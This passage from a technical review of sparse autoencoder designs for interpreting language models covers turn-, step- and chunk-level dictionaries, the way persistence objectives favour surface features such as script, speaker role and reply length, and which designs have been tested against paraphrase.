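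One related design uses a more natural unit of text, the conversation turn. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average over each turn and represent it with a fixed number of latents, regardless of its length. A language model rated these latents as describing a turn's high-level characteristics more completely than token-level latents did. The design makes long transcripts easier to study, but latents that describe a turn completely could still depend on particular words.

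*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) describes a dictionary that encodes a single reasoning step. The encoder takes the earlier steps and the current one as input, and the decoder reconstructs the current step token by token. The decoder can also use the earlier steps, so the code needs to contain only what the current step adds. But the decoder has to reproduce the step's exact text, so training still favors codes that preserve its wording.

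### Meaning is not the only thing that lasts

Most of these designs favour information that persists through a passage, but a text's language, format and source persist at least as well as its subject. For example, a persistence loss would reward the Arabic-script latent in the one-layer model, even though that latent is lexical, because it stays on through most of an Arabic passage and off elsewhere.

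Temporal Feature Analysis shows the same tendency in conversations. The predictable code separated the user's words from the assistant's and ordered them by position in the text. Speaker role and text position are useful context, but they don't describe what the speaker is talking about.

Bhalla and colleagues found something similar when they applied a Temporal SAE to pairs of chatbot replies that human raters had compared. Some of the latents that were more active on the rejected replies had relevant labels, such as crime or violence. Others had labels such as "transition words and phrases". The researchers attributed the higher activity of these latents to reply length, because the rejected replies averaged 49 tokens and the preferred ones 38.

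But some meanings are brief. A writer can abandon a plan in half a sentence, and the misspelt variable "rihgt" is an error at one point in the code. A method that rewards persistence could miss latents for such brief meanings, or leave them among the low-level latents with the token detectors.

### Which designs have faced a change of wording?

The table shows how researchers have tested the four main designs by changing the words and the meaning separately.

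| Design | Test | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenized SAE | isolated tokens only | Dooms and Wilhelm |
| Temporal SAE | cue words removed, and cue words without the reasoning | *Beyond Token Scale*, on its own version |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | none reported | |
| Chunk-level SAE | cue words removed, and cue words without the reasoning | *Beyond Token Scale*, which introduced the design |

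The Temporal SAE did worse than plain BatchTopK on the combined score from these tests, although its original paper reports better recognition of topics. The version in *Beyond Token Scale* used a larger model and allowed 128 active latents instead of 20, so the result may not apply to the original dictionaries. Also, a latent that follows a topic could do well in the original tests but fail to recognise a kind of reasoning.

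No one seems to have run Ma and colleagues' token injection test on any of the four designs. The chunk-level results come only from the team that proposed the method. That team tested five latents from each dictionary, one for each kind of reasoning, on rewritten passages. If the share found in the census holds for the whole Mean-Chunk dictionary, about 22,800 of its latents look conceptual, and almost none of them have been tested on paraphrased text.
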